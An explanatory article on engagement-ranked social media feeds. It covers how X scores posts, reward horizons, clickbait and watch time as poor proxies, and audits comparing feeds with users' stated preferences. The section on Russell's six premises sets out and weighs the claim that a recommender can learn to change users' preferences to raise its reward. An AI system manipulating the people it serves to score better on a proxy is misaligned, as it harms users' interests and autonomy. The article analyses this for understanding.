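# Recommender Systems That Optimise for Engagement and Change Their Users

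## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what they are accused of

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a particular person from far more than anyone could look through. Online shops use them to suggest products, and Netflix uses one to suggest films. On social media and video platforms, the recommender builds the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that users see when they open the app. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, cite figures of people spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion a day on YouTube in 2019, though not all of that time went to recommended items.

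The simplest feed is chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now default to ranking by engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and replies. An engagement-ranked feed first shows each user the items expected to draw the most engagement from them.

During the Netflix Prize era of 2006 to 2010, researchers competed to predict the ratings people would give films. But most platforms collect few explicit ratings and hold a vast record of what people bought, watched or lingered over, so engineers usually train their models to predict that behaviour (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*).

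### From millions of posts to one screen

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually clear view of how an engagement-ranked feed works because the company has published large parts of its code, first in 2023 and most fully in August 2026. Details differ between platforms, but De Pasquale and colleagues describe shopping sites and social media as using the same core method, which is to score every candidate item and show the highest-scoring ones first.

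No model could evaluate every post for every user, so the system first narrows the pool. Twitter's account of its 2023 system describes a first stage that reduced hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 candidates each time someone opened the timeline. Some came from accounts the user followed. To find the rest, the system looked at what people with similar interests had engaged with. It also placed users and posts among 145,000 overlapping communities and treated posts closer to the user as more relevant. According to X (2026), the newer version uses two neural networks to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One converts the user's history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked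 account.

A larger network then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining candidate in each of many ways. The list that X published in May 2026 includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and following the author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. The network bases its estimates on the user's own history of engagement. X has removed every hand-built signal of relevance from the model, so the network has to learn from behaviour that, for example, football fans should see football.

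The system then turns these estimates into one number per post:

score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a report at −100, and has to order three posts for one reader. The figures in this table are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score | Score if a reply weighs 4 |
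|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Article on local schools | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Insulting political post | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

The insulting post ranks first, with a score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.08 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.75. The reader is one-sixth as likely to like it as to like the photo, but four times as likely to reply to it, and a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If the platform cuts the reply weight to 4, the photo moves to the top, even though the predictions about the reader haven't changed. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish predicting responses, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment about what each response is worth. They also point out that because the terms are added, one kind of response can make up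 for the absence of another, so a post that will probably start no conversation can still rank high on likes and reposts.

X's real ranking weights became public in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing the post by copying its link, −31.2 for a block and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so some readers misread the formula when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. The weights also change over time. Li and Gao note that a reply counted 13.5 in the 2023 code.

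After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments to the order, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August 2026 code that its author prepared with AI help. Each further post by the same author loses part of its score, down to a quarter of the original. The system multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, may lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and spaces out similar posts. It inserts advertisements last.

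The published code gives an incomplete account of how X ranks posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 release and found 30 ranking weights, all set to a default of zero, with the working values stored outside the published code. They could therefore see which responses X predicted, but not which ones raised a post's ranking. The August 2026 release includes the weights, but Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it still omits the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

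### Logging, retraining and A/B tests

The platform logs which items appeared in the feed and what the user did with them, and it uses these records in two ways. A user's latest likes and replies become part of the history from which the network makes its next predictions, so the feed can change soon after the user's behaviour does. Engineers also retrain the network on the logs of all users. Twitter trained its 2023 ranking network continuously on interactions, explicitly to optimise for positive engagement.

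The system therefore partly produces its own training data. Users can respond only to items the system has shown them, so a missing click may mean that they weren't interested or that they never had the chance to click. Items near the top also get more attention simply because of their position. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a closed loop in which the system determines what people see and then learns from their reactions. Small distortions can grow each time the loop repeats.

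Retraining improves the forecasts, but companies usually use A/B tests for other choices, such as how to set the weights or whether to add a new source of candidates. They randomly assign users to the current version of the feed (A) or an altered one (B), then compare the two groups on measures such as time spent or the share of people who come back. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. If B does better, the company gives it to everyone and tests the next idea.

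A company might A/B test a rule like one in X's August 2026 code, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. Bekavac and Mayer found that the settings in X's code can take different values for different experiment groups, as an A/B test requires. Engagement can thus affect the feed both through the score that orders the posts and through the measure staff use to decide which versions to keep. A test that runs for several weeks also captures the effect of early recommendations on later visits, which no single score includes.

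### Reward, policy and horizon

Claims about what a recommender might learn to do to its users use terms from reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number that depends on the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger numbers in future. The number is called the reward, and the rule for choosing the next action from what the program has recorded is called the policy. A recommender's policy chooses a feed based on the user's history, and its reward is usually some measure of engagement.

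Designers have to choose the reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, regards this choice as the weak point of the approach. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), he argues that nobody can put every goal and exception that people care about into a reward function, with the right weight on each, or even know what they all are.

The number of future steps the reward covers also matters. A myopic recommender learns to maximise only the response to the next item or list it shows, while a long-horizon recommender learns to maximise total engagement over many future steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the engagement at the next step and r_T is the engagement at the last step counted. Designers often give distant steps somewhat less weight.

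A small calculation shows how the two differ. In this example, a user visits five times and sees one video on each visit. A comedy clip has a 30% chance of being watched on any visit. The first episode of a series has only a 20% chance, but a user who watches it on the first visit has a 90% chance of watching another episode on each of the remaining four.

- The myopic recommender starts with the clip, because 0.30 is more than 0.20. It makes the same choice every time, for an expected total of 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 videos watched.
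- The long-horizon recommender starts with the series. If the user watches the opening episode, the expected total is 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6. If not, the recommender falls back on clips for the other four visits and expects 1.2. Together that makes 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.88.

The long-horizon recommender accepts a worse first visit because of how that visit affects the user's later behaviour. This can be harmless. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a viewer discovers a new YouTube channel and then clicks on its other videos. It notes that the viewer has gained information and their preferences haven't changed. But the recommender would earn the same reward if the first video produced the extra watching by changing the viewer's tastes, because the reward measures only the watching and not its cause.

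X's published formula is myopic in this sense, because each score concerns one viewer's response to one post. It accounts for the future only where staff have added this by hand, for example through the positive weight on following the author. De Pasquale and colleagues describe recommenders trained by reinforcement learning as promising but largely experimental, and not yet widely deployed.

### Russell's claim and its six premises

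Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about the danger of machines that pursue badly chosen objectives, uses the social media feed as an existing example. Russell writes that content-selection algorithms typically aim to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they present. The solution, he writes, "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find things the user likes to click on.

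According to this argument, once users are predictable, the system can raise revenue by showing them items they are very likely to click. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way. In Russell's account, the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to increase its reward, just as any rational entity learns to modify its environment, and the consequences include a resurgence of fascism. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes a sentence in which Russell acknowledges that the algorithms are not particularly intelligent and attributes their influence to the billions of people they reach.

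The passage is short and packs several claims together. Taken apart, they are these:

1. The system maximises engagement.
2. Engagement is not what users want.
3. What the system shows changes users.
4. Some changed users yield more engagement because they are more predictable.
5. A learning algorithm can find and exploit this.
6. Deployed systems have done so.

Premise 1 can refer to different measures of engagement. Russell writes about clicks, X's score adds up many predicted responses and subtracts for blocks and reports, and a company's A/B tests may use another measure. Premise 2 requires only that what people click on differs from what they want often enough to matter.

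De Pasquale and colleagues give a compact way to write premise 3. Let x be a user's state at some moment, including interests and opinions, and y what the recommender shows at that moment. The user's next state is then f(x, y), a function of both, and premise 3 holds that y makes a real difference to the result. The meaning of the premise depends heavily on what x includes. Russell means preferences, but a feed that changes a user's mood for an hour, or what the user knows, satisfies the formula as well as one that changes political convictions.

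Premise 4 explains why changing a user can increase clicks. Suppose a feed has room for one item, and a user is equally likely to want cooking or politics on any given evening. If the system can't tell which, it gets a click at most half the time. If the user instead wants politics nine evenings in ten, the system can get a click 90% of the time by always showing politics. The change has to make it easier to guess what the user will click on, because a user who predictably ignores everything yields no clicks.

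Premise 5 concerns what training can discover, which the length of the horizon directly affects. A long-horizon recommender's reward includes the clicks that a changed user will make later. It is less obvious whether a myopic recommender could end up behaving the same way, and researchers have since studied this using causal analyses of a system's incentives. The premise does not assume that the software has intentions. A commenter on zdgroff's post notes that the model a company deploys is the one that did best in training. If changing users was a good way to do well, it makes no difference whether anyone would say the model means to do it.

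Premise 6 is a claim of historical fact about particular products. It could be false even if the other five were true.

A more familiar complaint about feeds is that they fill up with clickbait, items whose headline or picture attracts clicks that the content doesn't justify. This complaint needs only premises 1 and 2, because a system that maximises clicks will serve clickbait to people who click on it even if their tastes never change. Vendrov and Nixon make essentially the same charge when they write that popular recommenders optimise measures that are easy to improve but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They had also blamed recommenders for addiction and political radicalisation, but in a 2021 note they conceded that the evidence for such harms was quite weak and added that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees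 With You* (2026) makes a current version of the weaker charge about poor measures, that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

Adding premise 3 supports a moderate accusation that feeds show people extreme material because they click on it, and that some of them become more extreme as a result. Sceptics of Russell prefer this simpler account, in which the change in users is a by-product and the system would have shown the same posts to people who could not be changed. Russell makes the stronger claim that the policy earns its reward partly because it changes users, which requires all six premises.

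## Why clicks and watch time are poor measures of what users want

Both the complaint about clickbait and Russell's larger argument rest on premise 2, that engagement is not what users want. If someone clicks on an item or keeps watching it, the platform usually assumes that they want it. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that people report when asked a stated preference. Inferring preferences from behaviour is a sensible start, because people mostly click on things that interest them. Platforms have relied most on clicks and viewing time, which fail as measures of what users want for different reasons.

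### Clickbait

Readers decide whether to click before they see the article, so a click measures how attractive the headline makes the article look. A publisher can raise clicks by improving the article, or by writing a headline that promises something the article lacks.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) describes 32,487 experiments that Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait, ran between January 2013 and April 2015. In each experiment, the site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In one, 12.3% of visitors clicked on one headline and 5.5% on the other. The article was the same, so its quality can't explain the difference.

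Headlines commonly use a curiosity gap, leaving out just enough to make people want the rest. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early Upworthy success, a video first captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It drew 17 million views after staff changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". Across 8,977 of the site's experiments, the researchers found that vaguer wording won clicks when the competing headlines gave a lot away, but lost clicks when they were already very vague. A feed that maximises clicks will therefore favour headlines that withhold some information, but not all of it.

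Readers say they prefer something different from what their clicks suggest. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), a Facebook announcement, reports that in an initial survey, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. In response, Facebook began to take into account how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link, reasoning that those who came straight back probably hadn't found what they wanted. It also looked for links that drew many clicks but few likes or comments.

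*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) credits Facebook's reading-time measure with largely solving the clickbait problem, and with the collapse of Upworthy's business. The site's audience fell from 80 million visitors in November 2013 to 20 million a year later. The paper dates Facebook's change to the start of that period, nine months before El-Arini and Tang announced it, so it's hard to say how much of the fall it caused. However, *Clickbait detection* (2026) describes clickbait as persistent across online news, despite moderation and readers' growing awareness of it.

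### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube had the same problem with thumbnails, the still pictures that advertise a video. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), the company told creators how it had responded. Its search and suggestion features had favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded, in the company's own example, thumbnails showing cleavage. YouTube changed the suggestions in March 2012 and search in October to favour videos that kept people watching. The suggestions also took into account what a viewer would watch after the next video.

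Views immediately fell by 20%, according to a later account on the YouTube blog by Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the recommender. Total viewing time rose. The 2012 post presented this as good for viewers, on the grounds that people who watch more YouTube are happier with what they find.

Watch time can't separate hours people are glad to have spent from hours they spent because they didn't stop, though it does penalise videos that viewers abandon in disappointment. Goodrow concedes this with his own example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. According to a story carried by Arab News, he and his colleague Jim McFadden wanted to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only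 time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict ratings for viewers who don't answer.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the late-night viewer mathematically. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest would rather have it moved out of reach. In their model, the platform is also trying to make its users happy, and it fails only because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they want.

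Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self is likely to behave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user actually wants.

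Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The model calls this the span of the content.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The model calls this moreishness, after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

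At first the reflective self gets something from the feed. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

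average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness increases session length in the first formula and reduces value to the user in the second. If the net value would be negative, the user never opens the app, so session length and value are both zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average. The platform then tries several changes to the feed.

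| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Beyond the limit | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

As the feed becomes more moreish, sessions nearly triple in length while the user loses nine-tenths of the value. The longest sessions, of 15 items, occur when p is 10/11, where the net value is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user no better off than if they had stayed away. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

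In the last row, the platform has found content that keeps the reflective self interested for longer, and both session length and value double. But the platform could also have reached ten items per session by leaving q at 0.8 and raising p to 5/6, and the user would then get a net value of 5 instead of 20. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these it has done.

Making a feed more moreish can also help users if moreish items tend to be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. Net value then rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and sessions get longer too. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but net value falls. The longest sessions now last nearly 19 items, and their net value is again zero.

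Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging feed differs from the most valuable one, the engaging feed must either tempt users more strongly to keep going, or stay useful over more items while giving less value per item. The second case can arise even if users never act on impulse. A viewer who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer a short one that would have been enough.

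Engagement is a good guide when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. The paper bounds how much the user can lose in that case. For example, if moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, value (v) always stays within 0.1 of 3, and the most valuable feed lasts five items, the user loses at most about 1.3 out of a net value of roughly 10 when the platform maximises engagement. The paper compares such a feed to salad, which the host can safely refill.

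The users in this model never change, so engagement can fail as a measure even if feeds have no effect on what people want.

### What creators make when engagement decides who gets seen

Creators also change what they make in response to how platforms rank their work. De Pasquale and colleagues note that they move towards emotional and sensational formats known to draw engagement. In 2012, some creators told YouTube they had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish more of them, while others said they had lengthened theirs to collect more watch time. YouTube warned both groups that these changes might not work.

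Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model the competition between creators. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality to put into it and how many gaming tricks, meaning anything that raises engagement while making the item worse for the user. In their main example:

engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

value to the user = α + quality − tricks/t

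Here γ is the cost of tricks, which is less than 1, so gaining engagement through tricks takes less effort than through quality. α is the value of an item made with no effort, and t is the user's tolerance of tricks. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement score among those whose value to that user is at least zero. A creator earns only when the platform shows their item.

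Since tricks take little effort, creators add as many as the user will tolerate. To add more, they must also raise the item's quality to keep the user. If α and t are both 1, an item with one unit of tricks needs no quality, but an item with three units of tricks needs two units of quality. The model therefore predicts that the best items will also be among the most sensational, for example a carefully researched article under a lurid headline.

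Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds. They used the tweet author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Both correlations are weak, and likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are a form of engagement.

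The paper then compares engagement ranking with two simpler rules. One ranks items by quality alone, which is an ideal because platforms often can't observe quality. The other picks at random from the items the user would accept. Creators adapt to the rule in use, and the results depend on how much users differ in their tolerance of tricks.

| Outcome | Compared with | When engagement ranking does worse | When it doesn't |
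|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users | Random choice | Users are equally tolerant and effortless items have some value (α above 0) | If α is 0 or less, both rules leave equally tolerant users with zero |
| Quality of what users consume | Quality ranking | Users are equally tolerant and tricks cost something | The two tie if tricks are free |
| Total engagement | Quality ranking | Possible when users differ widely in tolerance | Users are equally tolerant |

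Random choice can beat engagement ranking because it gives creators no reason to use tricks. Suppose tricks take no effort and α is 1. Under random choice, creators add neither quality nor tricks, and the user gets an item worth 1. Under engagement ranking, they compete by adding both, until the tricks cancel out everything the user would have gained and the item is worth 0. This result depends on items made without effort being worth something, which is plausible for a friend's holiday photo but much less so for a film. In a variant with two levels of tolerance, either rule can do better.

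Ranking by engagement can even produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. If users differ widely in what they will tolerate, engagement ranking leads each creator to aim at one narrow group. Creators then invest little, because each can expect to win only a small share of the audience. Ranking by quality keeps them competing for everyone, which leads to better items.

When users are equally tolerant of tricks, tricks that take more effort lower the quality of what people consume, because creators still need them to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which saves creators the work of finding out what the system rewards. By that reasoning, X's release of its weights should help. But the argument is weaker if users differ in tolerance. In one case with ten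 levels of tolerance and tricks that take no effort, average quality is at most 0.1 when content is ranked by engagement, against 0.67 when it is ranked by quality.

The model assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. This assumption fits angry posts, whose tone is obvious at a glance, better than deceptive headlines, which work only because the reader can't yet judge the article.

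### How far ahead a user must look to steer the feed

Users might get round these problems by ignoring what they would rather not see until the system stops showing it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. The user again has two selves, but with different roles. The reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. The recommender has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, estimates which type it is serving, and chooses items to maximise total engagement.

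One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that calm music is worth 10 to this listener, while the singer's songs are worth 8 but keep them listening twice as long. Most other users like the singer, so the system recommends the songs by default.

If the listener always accepts the songs, the system has no reason to switch, because it gets twice as much engagement from them. The listener has to accept them less than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the system. Each refusal means giving up something worth 8 now for the sake of better recommendations later. Shirali shows that this pays only if

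horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the reward from the item the user really wants, r(a) is the reward from the tempting one, and the horizon is roughly how many interactions ahead the user takes into account. In this example the threshold is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 interactions. If the songs were worth 9, it would be 10. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts every song, and the system goes on recommending them.

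The threshold is highest when the two items are almost equally rewarding, which is also when the user loses least by giving in. The threshold applies only if other people's habits set the default. If enough listeners want calm music at work, the system will offer it even to those who don't plan ahead.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it subtracts 1 from the listener's reward, the threshold in the example drops from 5 interactions to 3.5, because the listener can now tell the system what they want and still enjoy some of the songs. YouTube lists "not interested" feedback among the signals it uses. Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each item will be and that the system has already learned how each kind of user behaves. Real users have to guess at both, so they may well find steering harder.

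### The case for trusting what people do

Defenders of engagement ranking can accept that clicks are a crude measure and still argue that behaviour is the best evidence available. People often say they want serious news and then don't read it, and a platform that overrode their choices would be imposing its own taste. YouTube expresses this view on its help page with the slogan "The algorithm follows the audience".

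Some evidence also supports the defence. Facebook and YouTube both noticed that clicks were misleading and used other behavioural data to correct the problem. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a 34-day experiment on a news site in which personalised ranking made readers more interested in the articles they were shown, without increasing the share that proved irrelevant after the click. Goodrow writes that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Trashy content therefore doesn't always keep people watching longer, and users can leave if a feed gets bad enough.

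The two-selves model limits where the first of these arguments applies. Facebook could correct for clickbait because disappointed readers came straight back, and this showed up in the data. But a viewer who can't stop watching produces the same data as one who is enjoying every minute, so collecting more of it doesn't help. YouTube's practice suggests the same, since it would have little need to ask viewers for star ratings if watch time already showed what they valued. Its tabloid result is also less reassuring than it looks, because a system meant to increase watch time had been recommending videos that reduced it until staff stepped in.

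The freedom to leave protects users only from feeds that are worse than nothing. In the worked example, the user stays for 14 items and gets a net value of 1, although the same platform could have given them 10. A good competitor would help by raising W, the value of doing something else, and Immorlica and colleagues expect platforms that rank by engagement to have trouble keeping users when they face competition. But until the user leaves, the platform sees only long sessions. It could learn more by also counting visitors. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest a moreish feed.

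A harder objection is that the model gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment, though someone who stays up late watching silly videos may simply have had a good time. The mathematics doesn't show that the reflective self is the real one. Still, some users turn on reminders to take a break, or delete an app they use every day. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to explain why these choices should count for less than another half-hour of watching.

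Engagement is a fair measure of what users want only where content is not very moreish and differs little in value. Neither the models nor a platform's engagement logs show how much of a real feed meets both conditions, so researchers have asked users about the posts in their own feeds.

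## Audits that compare feeds with what users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's ranking by comparing each person's ranked feed with a chronological one and asking that person about every post in both.

### Twitter's feed in February 2023

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online work. Each participant installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets in their ranked Twitter feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times over about two weeks, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total.

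For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they thought a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

In the full survey results, included in an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), 26% of ranked tweets expressed at least slight anger, against 18% of chronological ones. Among political tweets, 62% of ranked and 52% of chronological ones did. The paper reports most differences in standard deviations (SD), based here on how much chronological feeds vary from one user to another. Anger was 0.47 SD higher in the ranked feed, and hostility towards political opponents was 0.24 SD higher. After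 reading ranked tweets, participants felt angrier and, by a smaller margin, happier. They also felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents. Only longer experiments, including one on X, can show whether such feelings last.

Participants' answers about what they wanted to see differed much less between the two feeds:

| Tweets | Feed | Want to see | Indifferent | Don't want to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
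| All | Ranked | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| All | Chronological | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| Political | Ranked | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Political | Chronological | 60% | 24% | 16% |

Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed 0.06 SD higher overall than those in the other feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Both feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, so the ranking must have selected slightly better non-political tweets. Even on politics, participants wanted more than half of the tweets it selected.

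Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. By that measure users prefer ranking, but when asked about the posts they barely do. The ranked feed was harder to get right, though, because only 57% of its tweets came from accounts participants followed, compared with 69% in the chronological feed.

Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the study's ranked feeds, making up about 8% of all the ranked tweets, and 151 times in the chronological feeds. During the same weeks, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation was right, some of what participants disliked in the ranked feed may have come from that boost rather than from ranking for engagement.

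The participants were also younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43% in a 2020 national survey). The algorithm influences even the chronological feed, because people often discover the accounts they follow through the ranked feed.

### What happened when users' answers set the order

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want to see tweets like it. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random.

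They also tried a variant that subtracted half a point from any tweet expressing hostility towards political opponents. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted scored 0.5 instead of 1, which still ranked it above a civil tweet that left the reader indifferent, which scored 0. The penalty therefore changed the order only among tweets that the reader had rated equally.

The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in SD.

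| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisan hostility in the tweets | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

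The gain in the last row is large by design, since the new feeds used those same answers to pick the tweets. The first two rows are better evidence on premise 2. If people had wanted all the anger that Twitter's ranking added, ranking by their answers would have kept it, but most of it disappeared. The feed ranked by their answers was still slightly angrier than the chronological one.

The reranked feed was calmer mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common, making up 34% of political tweets in Twitter's ranking and 33% in the feed based on stated preferences. The half-point penalty cut this to 17%.

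Ranking by what people say they want could show them more views they already agree with. The version of the study published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University reports that the feed based on stated preferences had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from opponents. Twitter's ranking mainly increased the share from opponents, from 11% in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one. The share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%.

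This may be partly because there were few tweets to choose from. About half had come from the engagement ranking, so they may have included few civil tweets from the other side. A platform could search through far more tweets.

### Users' values and X's ranking in 2024

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied whether X's feed favours what its users care about in life, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets. In September and October 2024, Epstein's team recruited a nationally representative sample of 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

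Participants first rated their own values, using a list of 19 that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed and tested across cultures. The list includes caring, tradition, hedonism and the security of society. A browser extension then collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from "For You", X's ranked feed. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed.

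The researchers looked at which posts X's ranking promoted from followed accounts into the For You feed. The ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and held back those expressing caring, dependability and concern for nature.

The paper uses a rank correlation to compare these patterns with people's own values. The correlation is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

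| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranking promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the ranking promotes, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's ranking then favoured posts that fitted those values less well. Across all participants, the correlation between their values and what the ranking promoted was −0.15. The mismatch is better established for Democrats than for Republicans, for whom the figure was close to zero and changed sign in the repeat study. Participants also overestimated how well their feeds suited them.

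Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter found that the ranking doubled the right-leaning share of political tweets seen by left-leaning users, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the left-leaning share was 21% with or without the ranking.

A correlation of −0.15 is weak. The figures for what the ranking promotes also seem to describe its general tendencies across all participants. If so, they show that X tended to favour posts unlike what most participants cared about, not that it served each user the opposite of their own values. People may also want to read about values they don't hold. Someone who cares little for tradition, for example, may still want to know what its defenders are saying. The study is therefore less direct evidence for premise 2 than the answers to the question Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet.

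### How a few replies could steer the feed

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

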